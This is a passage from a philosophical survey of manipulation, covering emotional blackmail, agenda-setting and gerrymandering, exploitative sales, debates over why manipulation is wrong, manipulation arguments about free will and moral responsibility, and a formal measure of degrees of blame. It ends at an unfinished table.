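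Emotional blackmail is pressure in the form of a conditional threat. Suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya if she goes her own way. She can no longer both go her own way and keep his friendship, so Irving has changed her situation. Mills distinguishes changing the external features of a choice from changing its internal ones, and counts only some of the internal changes as manipulation. By that standard, Irving isn't manipulating Tonya, but Iago manipulates Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that emotional blackmail interferes with someone's psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief does.

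It also matters whether Irving is threatening Tonya or warning her. If her plan would really hurt him, telling her so gives her a fact that a friend would want to know. If he would sulk only to make her give in, he is creating the penalty himself. A wary Tonya might notice that sulking will gain him nothing once she has gone, and expect him to get over it, unless he wants her to take his threats seriously next time. Greenspan makes the related point that we could dismiss other people's agitation or coldness more easily if we knew they had staged it. Emotional blackmail therefore often depends on the target mistaking a tactic for a feeling, which Noggle can count as a mistake. If Tonya knows that the sulking is a tactic and that Irving will go through with it, she may be making no mistake. Her complaint is then that he is using their friendship to penalize her for a decision that is hers to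 make.

Some philosophers have looked for a single fault behind both tricks and pressure. Baron finds it in the influencer's character. For her, manipulativeness is the vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to steer other people. The opposite vice is steering them too little, as when a host fails to stop a drunken guest from driving home. But someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop also tries too hard, and he is annoying but not manipulative.

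### Agendas and ballots

The political scientist William Riker coined the term "heresthetic" for situational manipulation in politics, meaning "structuring the world so you can win". In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he describes the chairman of an aviation club who arranged the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his own preference would win.

A simplified club with three members shows how this can work. Lee ranks the planes A, B, C. Mia ranks them B, C, A, and Noor ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each time by two to one. The chairman has to hold a vote between two planes, then one between the winner and the third. If he starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If he starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever plane he saves for last will win, so he saves the one he wants. In each vote,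 every member votes for the plane she prefers, and nobody believes anything false.

As Noggle reports, Riker saw nothing wrong with this. Different voting orders would have given different results, so the club had no settled preference for the chairman to thwart. Riker also thought it odd to require a man to act against himself. But the chairman could have drawn lots. The order would still have decided the result, though nobody would have picked it for that purpose. So the need for some voting order doesn't excuse the chairman's choice of this one.

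The members can also vote strategically. Suppose the chairman wants C and starts with A against B. Lee, who likes C least, can see that A would then lose to C. If she votes for B instead, B beats A and then C, and she gets her second choice rather than her last. A chairman who expects this will start with B against C. Now everyone can see that A would beat B in the final vote but lose to C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and C. Mia and Noor prefer C, so C wins. Looking ahead protected Ana from worthless sales talk, but when the members look ahead, it only changes the order the chairman needs to get C.

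Voting theorists would call Lee's vote manipulation. They call a voting rule manipulable if, in some situation, a voter can get a result she prefers by misstating her preferences on her ballot. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that every rule for picking a single winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance, is manipulable if at least three options can win and no single voter always gets her way. This sense of the word has nothing to do with bypassing reason. Lee manipulates the rule, and if everyone treats a ballot as a move in a contest, she deceives nobody. The theorem shows that opportunities like hers exist under every such rule, but it doesn't settle whether it is fair to use them.

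Noggle finds Riker less convincing on gerrymandering, which means drawing electoral districts to favour one party. With nine voters in three equal districts, a party with only four supporters can win two seats by putting two of them in each of two districts. There may be no uniquely correct map, but some maps represent voters more proportionally than others. Noggle also notes that a gerrymander is still a gerrymander when the party admits to it, which is a problem for Whitfield's view that manipulators obscure their intentions. He suggests that this kind of manipulation may be a power grab, in which someone uses an administrative task, such as drawing boundaries or setting an agenda, to gain power the task was not meant to give them.

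In practice, procedural detail usually helps politicians hide what they do. Andrew Sabl argues that they can release so much of it that most people cannot follow how they are using the rules. Working this out often isn't worth an outsider's time.

### Sellers under competition

A market also sets the terms on which people choose, though no one is in charge of it. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that if sellers in a competitive market can profit from a weakness in their customers, some will, and they will take business from sellers who hold back.

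The warranty shows how this could happen. Suppose half of all customers are naive and pay 100 for cover against an expected repair bill of 60. A shop earns 40 from each of them, or 20 per customer on average, and competition will push it to take about 20 off the price of its laptops. An honest shop that sells no bad warranties doesn't have this extra profit, so it cannot match that price. Wary customers buy the cheap laptop and decline the warranty, which leaves them 20 better off. Naive customers end up 20 worse off, because they save 20 on the laptop but lose 40 on the warranty.

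This argument needs a way to tell a weakness from a preference. Skwire objects that Akerlof and Shiller too readily see irrationality in choices they wouldn't make themselves. That objection applies most clearly when the purchase is the only evidence of a weakness, since some customers have good reason to insure. If customers stopped buying once they learned the true failure rate, that would be better evidence of exploitation.

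### Steering people within the rules

If the chairman and the seller who threatens Ana's return right do anything wrong, the wrong seems to lie in how they treat other people's claims, because their targets reason soundly. In 2023 Sophie Gibert went further and argued that even when manipulation does worsen someone's reasoning, that isn't what makes it wrong. In an abstract printed by the German website Soziopolis (2023) in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, she rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously.

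She relies on cases in which someone interferes with another person's reasoning and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), an unpublished reply to her, describes several. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe, so that he makes risky, bad plays. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties look cheap afterwards. A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender.

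If making someone reason badly were wrong in itself, these people would have done something at least slightly wrong, even if they were justified. Gibert thinks they haven't, and adds that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. She concludes that manipulation is wrong only if, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. In a business negotiation, it is permissible to flatter a man's ego but wrong to bring up sensitive information about him so that he will be too ashamed to negotiate well, presumably because he has a right to privacy.

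Gibert could say that the scheming surgeon, who blurs his scanner, acts wrongly because his patients have a right to good information. But the lazy surgeon with a poor scanner infringes the same right. If the scheming surgeon does something worse, Gibert has to find a further right that only the scheming surgeon infringes.

Parmer first replies that many people do object to tactics like those in Gibert's cases. Referees can penalise a rugby player for faking an injury, and American judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should not bluff at all and should look for an agreement that suits both.

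But Parmer also argues that manipulation could be wrong by default even if all of Gibert's cases were innocent. It is normally wrong to knock someone out, but a boxer who does so in the ring doesn't wrong his opponent. On Parmer's view, the conventions of a sport or a courtroom can exempt manipulation in the same way, for the sake of a common good such as an enjoyable game or a fuller body of evidence. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong by default.

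Gibert anticipated the appeal to conventions. She argues that if people who enter a negotiation give up their right against having others worsen their reasoning, they should have no complaint about any tactic that does so, yet the shamed negotiator does. She finds it mysterious that people should give up this right only where a tactic infringes none of their other rights. Parmer answers that waiving one right never waives the rest. A woman who invites a guest into her house can still complain if he smashes her furniture, though not that he is trespassing. Likewise, the shamed negotiator can complain about the violation of his privacy, though not about manipulation.

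Parmer's comparison with boxing shows that Gibert's cases do not refute the view that manipulation is wrong by default. It doesn't establish that view, because we have independent grounds for thinking that hitting people is wrong. The comparison also fits some cases better than others. Boxers and basketball players know that they are in a contest and can use the same tactics in return. A man who walks into a shop for a sweater hasn't agreed to a contest, and he may never learn why he saw the suits first. Parmer says he would treat sales tactics the same way as tactics in business negotiation, but it is hard to see how a customer can waive a right by following a convention that only the shop knows about.

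Gibert also has to identify an infringed right in every wrongful case. In one case she discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks it is ad hoc to accept a right against being misled but deny a right against being manipulated, at least without a general theory of such rights.

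Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own account suggests another reply, that turning a person's responsiveness to reasons against her wrongs her even if it infringes no other right. The seller who frightens Ana with true stories until she overcounts the risk doesn't lie to her, threaten her or invade her privacy. Gibert could say that he does nothing wrong, or that Ana has a right not to have someone use her own judgement against her, but the second would be a right against manipulation under another name. Renzo's account has the opposite difficulty, because it seems to imply that the basketball player wrongs her opponent, to whom she seems to do exactly what Renzo describes. He could borrow Parmer's idea that the conventions of the game exempt her.

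### Would the influencer admit it?

Dowding and Oprea begin with what the influencer could honestly say and turn to rights later. They hold that influence is free of manipulation only if it meets two conditions, which they call suitable reasons and testimonial honesty. Under the first, the influencer must offer considerations that he himself regards as supporting what he wants the target to believe or do. These need not be decisive for him, so a teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer. Under the second, he must intend to give relevant and true information, and must not hide facts that bear on his intentions.

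Dowding and Oprea illustrate the difference with Gorin's case of James, who persuades his cousin Jacques that God does not exist so that Jacques will kill himself. James believes his arguments, but he doesn't think they give anyone a reason to die, so he fails the condition of suitable reasons. They treat him as meeting the condition of honesty, which seems generous, since he presumably doesn't mention that he stands to inherit.

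Someone who rearranges a cafeteria or an agenda without comment gives the target no reasons to assess, so Dowding and Oprea count most situational influence as manipulative to some degree. To judge the degree, they imagine what the influencer would say if he were trying to be truthful and relevant, then ask how embarrassed he would be to say it and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. A cafeteria manager could comfortably explain that she puts the healthy food at eye level because people tend to take what they see there, but a supermarket manager would be less comfortable explaining that the store sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder.

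We can extend this hypothetical disclosure test to other tactics. Suppose Ana wants to buy a used laptop and says she can't go above 400, though she would pay 500. The owner says he can't take less than 450, though he would take 350. Ana's disclosure would be "I named a false limit to get a lower price." She fails the honesty condition, but the owner could hardly feel wronged, because he did the same. So her bluff is manipulative, but only mildly. A poker player can happily announce beforehand that she will bluff, but disclosing each bluff would ruin the game. The result of the test can therefore depend on whether we ask people to disclose a practice or a particular move.

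Irving's guilt trip does worse. If he reminds Tonya of everything he has done for her while privately thinking that she owes him nothing, then to disclose everything he would have to say "I want you to feel guilty, though you have no reason to." Most people would be embarrassed to say that and would resent hearing it. But if Irving sincerely believes that Tonya is in his debt, he could disclose everything without shame. Like Noggle's sincere racist, he escapes the charge of manipulation because he believes what he says.

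The seller who flags every fragile laptop and some of the sturdy ones has already published how his test works. He can also honestly regard a flag as a reason to buy the warranty, at least if he flags slightly fewer sturdy laptops than the maximum. If his leaflet adds that he chose the errors to sell as many warranties as possible, he meets both conditions, so on this account he isn't manipulating Ana. He might still be embarrassed to read that sentence aloud to her, but embarrassment can be a sign of hard bargaining as well as of manipulation.

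To meet the condition of honesty, the chairman would have to tell his club, "I left this plane until last because the last one wins." If he kept quiet, members who wanted another plane would probably feel manipulated. But even if he told them, he might still get his plane unless they could make him change the order.

The table compares these tactics, and the threat to Ana's return right, under four accounts. Gibert's column covers whether each tactic is wrong, and the other columns cover whether it is manipulative. Most of the verdicts are inferred from the accounts rather than published by their defenders.

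| Tactic | Mistake Account | Pressure account | Dowding and Oprea | Gibert: wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening the return right | No, if Ana gives in sensibly | Yes | No, if the seller is open about his purpose | Only if the right was already hers |
| Bluffing about a limit | Yes, if the owner believes it | No | Yes, but mildly | No |
| Guilt trip | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes, if Irving thinks the guilt undeserved | Only if it infringes some other right |
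| The seller's flagged test | No | No | No, if he publishes his purpose | Only if Ana has a right to fuller information |
| Agenda trick | No | No | Yes, unless the chairman explains it | Only if members have a right to an impartial chairman |

Disclosure works better against tricks than against traps. A false story about a bad batch of laptops stops working once the seller admits he made it up. But Smith told the admitting officer his plan, and she still had to admit him. The seller who threatens Ana's return right has to tell her about the threat for it to work.

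Mark White argues that manipulation by businesses is less objectionable than manipulation by governments, partly because customers expect it and can shop elsewhere. Dowding and Oprea reply that customers can leave only if they notice the tactic and can find a seller who doesn't use it. If Akerlof and Shiller are right about competition, such a seller may be hard to find.

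## Responsibility when a person's values were implanted

Most of the influencers so far have left their targets' basic values alone, but the dean who hired psychologists to brainwash Beth changed hers. Suppose that Beth, now a tireless scholar, skips her sister's wedding to finish a paper. She acts on her own values, and nobody is lying to her or pressuring her, but the psychologists implanted those values. Whether she deserves her sister's blame depends on whether it matters how a person came to have her values.

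Philosophers of free will use cases like Beth's, rather than guilt trips, because they want the origin of a person's values to be the only unusual thing about her. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip may be confused or weak-willed, which might excuse her by itself. An imaginary brainwasher can leave his victim calm, well informed and able to deliberate.

### The manipulation argument

Compatibilists, unlike incompatibilists, think that people could be responsible for what they do even if determinism were true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature together allowed only one future. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument that incompatibilists build on manipulation:

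1. The victim of a certain kind of manipulation is not free or responsible when she does what the manipulator wanted.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not free or responsible either.

A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. Philosophers call rejecting the first a hard-line reply, because it means holding the victim responsible, and rejecting the second a soft-line reply.

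Derk Pereboom's version has four stories, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts thinking about what to do. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is bound to decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they do not interfere afterwards.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, with the same result.
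4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world who came to reason this way without any manipulators.

In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) lists the compatibilist conditions that Plum meets in all four of Pereboom's stories. Plum acts from his character, and he wants to act on the desires that move him. He responds to a range of reasons, and he can grasp moral reasons and use them to control his behavior. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first story. He finds no difference between any story and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every story.

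Buckareff objects to the step from the first story to the second. He borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and produces the matching movements. The man moves as he intended, but the movements are not his intentional actions, because whether they happen is up to someone else. Buckareff argues that the button does the same to Plum, who therefore does not even decide intentionally, let alone freely.

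The comparison is not exact, since Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between an intention and a movement, whereas the button is pressed before Plum starts to reason. Buckareff can answer that making up one's mind begins earlier, with the intention to settle a question. But his argument covers only direct interference, so Pereboom could start from the second story instead. He would then need people to judge, without help from the first story, that the programmed Plum is not responsible.

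### Chuck, Sally and Natalie

Alfred Mele compares two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but part of him held back. He freely set out to get rid of his reluctance and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night, and her values kept her from even wanting to seriously hurt anyone. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased those values and installed Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values, sees no good reason not to act on it if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon.

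When they kill, Chuck and Sally have much the same values and a similar ability to recognise and respond to reasons. Many people still judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. Mele concludes that responsibility can depend on how someone came to be the way she is. Compatibilists and incompatibilists could both accept this, as Testa notes in *Manipulated Agents. A Window to Moral Responsibility*, a review of Mele's 2019 book of the same name.

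In a variant of the case, psychologists change Paru, who was also kind, as they changed Sally, but Paru's world is not deterministic. Until the last moment, she might kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin or pass out. She kills Peter. If Paru is not responsible either, determinism cannot be the reason, and incompatibilists who believe that people do act freely need another explanation.

Testa doubts that we should trust our reactions to events so unlike anything that has happened. Mele replies that incompatibilists such as Pereboom use equally strange cases, but as Testa says, their arguments may have the same fault. Mele's better reply is that he is asking what responsibility consists in, and that a theory that claims to give sufficient conditions for it has to be right about imaginary people too.

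We might also be reluctant to blame Sally because we blame the psychologists instead. To test this, philosophers imagine Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night and changed her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She wakes up, deliberates in a similar way and kills her neighbour. Many people think Natalie isn't responsible either, although there is nobody else to blame.

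### How the values got there

Bypassing views hold that Sally is not responsible because she acquired her new values through a process that bypassed her control over her mental life. People can normally examine a value, endorse it, and keep or revise it. Neither Sally nor Natalie had a chance to do so before her new values were in place, Sally because of the psychologists and Natalie because of the storm. These views therefore explain both cases in the same way.

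Bypassing alone cannot be enough to excuse someone, because it probably happens to everyone. Mele's example is Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack. He gives in about 5% of the time, which adds up to about nine snacks over the six months. Carl also has similar urges of his own, and it is hard to believe that he is responsible for the snacks he eats because of those but not for these nine.

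Mele's full condition is therefore much narrower. On his view, someone is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the act attracted her.
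- As a result, either she could not bring herself to do otherwise, or she could do so only because of other values that she acquired in the same way.

This excuses Sally and Natalie but not Carl, whose own resolution was still there to help him resist.

Ernie, another of Mele's characters, is a harder case for bypassing views. The goddess Diana knows the laws of nature and the state of her deterministic universe. She creates a zygote that will grow into Ernie because she knows that in thirty years he will do something she wants done. Bernie has exactly the same life and does the same thing, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Ernie forms his values as Bernie does, so nothing bypasses his control over them. Yet many people think that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, or is less responsible than Bernie.

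### Another agent's design

Manipulator-focused views can explain the difference because Ernie, unlike Bernie, carries out another person's plan (Diana's). *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares several of these views.

Gideon Yaffe imagines a prisoner whose jailer has kept him in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile to rebel. A second prisoner grows up in the same conditions by misfortune. If the first had started to become rebellious, his jailer would have corrected him, but no one would have corrected the second. Yaffe concludes that the first is less free, because fewer lives were open to him.

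However, Sally seems no more responsible if her psychologists die as soon as they finish, so that they can no longer correct anything. In a well-known case from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain, ready to step in if he is about to make the wrong choice, but the man makes the right choice on his own. He too had fewer lives open to him, yet he seems responsible for what he chose.

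Robyn Repko Waller avoids this problem by requiring that the manipulator actually intervene. On her view, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about, unless she arranged for that herself. This condition covers Sally and Ernie, but it also covers Carl if he eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. Waller can accept that the suggestion makes Carl very slightly less to blame. Her condition still does not explain why Diana's design should reduce Ernie's responsibility so much more than a friend's suggestion reduces Carl's.

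Accidents are a further difficulty. Suppose the psychologists wanted another woman, Hallie, to kill her neighbour, but had the wrong address and changed Sally by mistake. Sally then kills George. If she was innocent in the original story, she seems just as innocent here, even though her act was not part of anyone else's design.

Natalie is the simplest counterexample to manipulator-focused views, since no agent did anything to her. Their defenders are often happy to conclude that she is responsible. Someone who finds that hard to believe can instead hold a bypassing view and accept that Ernie is responsible, as John Martin Fischer does. This second position seems easier to accept, because Ernie had thirty years to examine his values and Natalie had less than a day.

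### Liu's machine

Xiaofei Liu defends the manipulator-focused side with a variation on Pereboom's stories. Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals give him his character, values and ways of reasoning, and prompt him to think in particular ways. He still thinks like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He kills White under the signals' influence.

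Liu argues that this Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so compatibilists should hold him responsible. The lack of a manipulator is therefore not a problem for manipulator-focused views, but bypassing theorists face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world and give up compatibilism. If they hold him responsible, they must hold him equally responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals, which is the hard-line reply they wanted to avoid.

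De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that Liu describes the signals differently in the two halves of the dilemma. If the signals suddenly overturn Plum's values, as the storm overturned Natalie's, he is not responsible. Accepting this does not commit anyone to excusing ordinary people, whose values seldom change this way even if determinism is true. If the signals are more like a friend's provoking words, Plum is responsible, and he would also be responsible if a person had sent them. De Marco thinks this result is hardly counterintuitive. De Marco also suggests that between these extremes, Plum's responsibility could decrease as the change becomes more severe.

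This answers the dilemma but leaves a difficulty in Liu's original case, in which Plum grows up with the signals. De Marco considers both strong and weak signals sent over a lifetime, and admits that such cases are hard to judge. A child who got his first values from the machine had no earlier values for it to overturn, so Mele's condition does not excuse him. He is closer to the Plum whose family and community trained him to be selfish, so a bypassing theorist needs a view about how much control children have over their first values.

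### Responding to reasons with a mechanism of one's own

The most developed compatibilist theory with a historical condition comes from Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They focus on the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or a reflex. According to *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness*, the control they require for responsibility depends on two factors, one of which is that the mechanism be the agent's own. This control does not require the ability to choose differently, which they think determinism might rule out.

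The other condition is that the mechanism be moderately responsive to reasons. It must enable the agent to recognise an intelligible range of reasons, including moral ones, and to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least some circumstances. Sally may well meet this condition, since she would not have killed George if she had expected to be caught, and she can presumably still understand why other people think killing is wrong.

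Sally is more likely to fail the ownership condition. People make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as responsible for what results from it. Taking responsibility for a type of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, covers the actions it later produces. Sally took responsibility for the deliberation she grew up with, but not for whatever the psychologists put in its place.

Fischer treats Pereboom's stories in the same way, as Pereboom discusses in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. He thinks Plum is not responsible in the story where neuroscientists manipulate him by pressing a button, because Plum does not own the mechanism behind his decision. In the story where Plum was programmed, he can be responsible because he has had time to make his reasoning his own.

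To apply the ownership condition, we must decide when one mechanism has replaced another. Sally still deliberates by comparing her desires with her values, so arguably she has the same mechanism with different values. In that case, she already took responsibility for it, and the condition does not excuse her. If a change of values is enough to make a new mechanism, a religious convert may not own her mechanism the day after her conversion. Fischer and Ravizza need a criterion between these two, such as Mele's distinction between radical bypassing and other changes.

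Another way to excuse Sally is to say that people are responsible only if they can do the right thing for the right reasons, which she perhaps no longer can. This condition doesn't depend on how she got her values. But suppose the psychologists give Sally's old values to Chuck, who then does a series of charitable deeds. He can now do the right thing for the right reasons, so on this view he deserves praise. Some defenders accept that, but many people judge that Chuck deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame.

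### Holding the victim responsible

Frankfurt holds that a person's responsibility does not depend on how she came to have the attitudes she acts on. On this view, Sally is as responsible as Chuck if her desires, values and choice fit together as his do.

*Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, whose subtitle calls its author a hard-liner, says that a soft-line reply to Pereboom is ill-advised. A common worry about such replies is that whenever a compatibilist adds a condition that the victim fails to meet, an incompatibilist can invent a new victim who meets it. Ernie is a counterexample of this kind to bypassing views.

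The best-known hard-line reply, from Michael McKenna, reverses Pereboom's order by starting with the ordinary Plum of the fourth story. An open-minded inquirer who is undecided about determinism should be undecided about whether this Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the stories, she should also be undecided about the Plum in the story where neuroscientists pressed the button.

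McKenna argues that our judgements about responsibility evolved with our ordinary practices and become unreliable in very different circumstances. This is his answer to the objection that people feel sure about the button case and unsure about ordinary determinism, so the firmer judgement should settle the other. If he is right, Pereboom cannot simply assume his first premise, but whether Plum is responsible remains an open question.

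For more positive support, hard-liners cite real people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control, as some new parents and religious converts report. We hold these people responsible for what they do afterwards. But most of them keep many of their old values and can use them to assess the new ones, which Sally could not do.

McKenna also makes the hard line easier to accept by distinguishing an act from the character behind it. He holds that Sally is responsible for killing George but not for being the sort of person who would, whereas Chuck is responsible for both. Others hold that she is responsible for the killing to a lesser degree. Montminy and Tinney, for instance, argue that Plum is less to blame in the button story because doing the right thing was harder for him than for an ordinary person.

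### How people judge manipulated agents

Since the manipulation argument relies on what people find intuitive, psychologists and philosophers have tested its premises on non-specialists. Testa reports that in surveys Mele ran with a team of psychologists, most respondents judged that Chuck was responsible and Sally was not.

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven online experiments, run at Berkeley with 480 people in each, that tested which features of manipulation matter. Every participant read one version of one of six stories in which one party causes another to cause someone's death. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him desperately want to kill someone, so he deliberately knocks over the table and kills a man named Cedric. In another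 version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded.

Participants rated free will, moral responsibility, blame and causation from 1 to 7, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The table gives the average for second parties who intended the death.

| Difference in the first party | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
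| Intends the second party's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also uses a drug, subliminal signal or similar means | 5.42 | 3.63 |
| Full manipulator instead of an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 |

A manipulator's intentions lowered the ratings by about half a point, and bypassing lowered them by nearly two points. Ratings fell below the midpoint of 4 only with bypassing. It made no significant difference whether the first party was human, acted deliberately, or merely foresaw what the second would do.

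Murray and Lombrozo conclude that, judged by ordinary intuitions, the argument's two premises cannot both be true. People excuse the victim only when there is bypassing, and determinism doesn't involve bypassing. This fits an earlier study by Adam Feltz, who tested Pereboom's four stories and found that people on average denied Plum's responsibility only in the first. But he also found that people excused someone less when the cause was a brain tumour than when it was an intentional manipulator, which gives some support to views that focus on the manipulator.

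The experiments have limits. Murray and Lombrozo excluded between 121 and 202 further people from each, mostly for failing a comprehension question or sharing an internet address. The size of the effects varied between stories, and they admit that it was hard to match the versions exactly. For example, the drugged businessman has a desperate urge, while the other kills to spare himself a scalding. The second motive is worse, which may explain some of the difference in ratings. The drug also gives the first businessman one new desire rather than a whole new set of values like Sally's.

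### What Sally's psychologists bypassed

Sally deliberates about killing George by comparing her desire to kill him with her values, looking for reasons against it and making a plan. The psychologists bypassed her control over which values she has, but not her deliberation about this choice. The imaginary subliminal advertisement bypasses deliberation instead, so its victims buy a Coke without thinking about it but keep their values. One can therefore agree with Gorin that manipulators need not bypass their targets' reasoning and still hold that bypassing Sally's control over her values explains why she is innocent.

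When the seller lied to Ana or frightened her, he didn't change her values. Spending several visits getting her to want cover for everything she owned was closer to what Sally's psychologists did. But she still had her old values and could have used them to question the new desire.

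## Ordinary manipulation as an excuse, and how blame is shared

Unlike Sally, the target of an ordinary manipulator can't plead that someone replaced her values, so if she does something wrong she needs a different excuse. Suppose a drug harms 60% of people with a certain heart condition and 1% of everyone else. A nurse's colleague knows that a patient has the condition, but he tells the nurse that the patient's heart is healthy, to hide that he forgot to order a safer drug. The nurse gives the patient the drug, and it harms the patient.

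The nurse wanted the patient to recover, and she would have refused to give the drug if she had known the truth. It is less clear how far that excuses her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists Todd Long and Patrick Todd among the few philosophers who have connected everyday manipulation with the free-will debate.

### What excuses the target

Long, in *Epistemic Conditions for Moral Responsibility and Information Manipulation*, argues that people can be responsible for what they do even when they have reasoned from manipulated information, and even if the manipulation was so radical that they would not otherwise have done it. This is easier to accept if, like Long, we distinguish responsibility from blame. The nurse considered what she had heard and decided to give the drug. The decision was hers, and the patient's family can reasonably ask her to explain it.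 Her explanation may show that she doesn't deserve blame.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold someone responsible only if she had enough control over the act and was in a good enough position to know what she was doing. The lie left the nurse in control but kept her from knowing the fact that mattered. A clerk's error in the patient's notes would have had the same effect and excused her equally well. So a lie excuses its target in the same way that any innocent ignorance does.

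Ignorance excuses only what would have been acceptable if the false belief had been true. The nurse meets this condition, since giving the drug to someone with a healthy heart is ordinary care. As Renzo points out, Othello's ignorance does not excuse him, because he would have had no right to kill Desdemona even if she had been unfaithful.

Someone who gives in to pressure usually knows what she is doing, so she needs an excuse other than ignorance. Suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she breaks a promise to help a neighbour move house. She can say that she would have lost a friend if she had kept the promise, and the neighbour may accept that. If Irving wants her to lie in court and send an innocent man to prison, the same loss excuses very little.

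Weakness of will is a poorer excuse. If Irving nags Tonya until she signs a false statement while still thinking that she shouldn't, she can't plead ignorance, and she herself judged that she should put up with the nagging rather than sign. She can say only that holding out was hard, which is some excuse, and a better one if he kept her up all night.

A target who reasoned well from true beliefs has hardly any excuse. Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* describes a case in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, an armed robber who believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, thinking it 80% likely that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Omar wanted revenge but could have resisted the desire. He was right about the facts and nobody pressured him, so Stringer's scheming does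 nothing to excuse him.

The accounts of manipulation have implications for how far the target is excused, though their defenders mostly haven't spelled them out. On the literal bypassing account, the target never made a decision, which would be a nearly complete excuse. On Noggle's Mistake Account, targets with false beliefs have a strong excuse, and targets who act against their own judgement have a weak one. On the pressure account, the worse refusing would have been for the target, the stronger the excuse. Gorin, Gibert, and Dowding and Oprea put the fault in what the influencer does, so on their accounts someone can be manipulated and still have no excuse.

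### A formula for degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a number between 0 and 1 for how much someone is to blame for a bad outcome. Suppose she did *a* when she could have done *b*. They begin with how much more likely *a* made the outcome, judged before she acted:

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if she does *a*) − Pr(outcome if she does *b*))

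They then reduce this figure if *b* would have cost her more than *a*:

degree relative to *b* = δ × (*N* − max(cost of *b* − cost of *a*, 0)) / *N*

*N* is a number greater than the cost of any act open to her. The larger *N* is, the less her costs count. If she had several alternatives, her degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure any of them gives.

Costs include effort, emotional strain and danger. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but Bob's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0 if the cost of saving Tom is close to *N*.

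Assume that the nurse could have refused to give the drug without any loss to herself or harm to the patient. She believed that giving it carried a 1% risk, so her degree is 0.01. Her colleague put the risk at 60% and was sure that she would believe him. If he had told her the truth, she would have refused, so his degree is 0.60. If he had thought she was only 50% likely to believe him, his degree would have been 0.30.

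The table adds cases in which the nurse knows about the heart condition and her colleague uses other tactics. *N* is 100, and the costs are invented.

| The nurse's situation | Added risk | Cost of refusing | Her degree |
|---|---|---|---|
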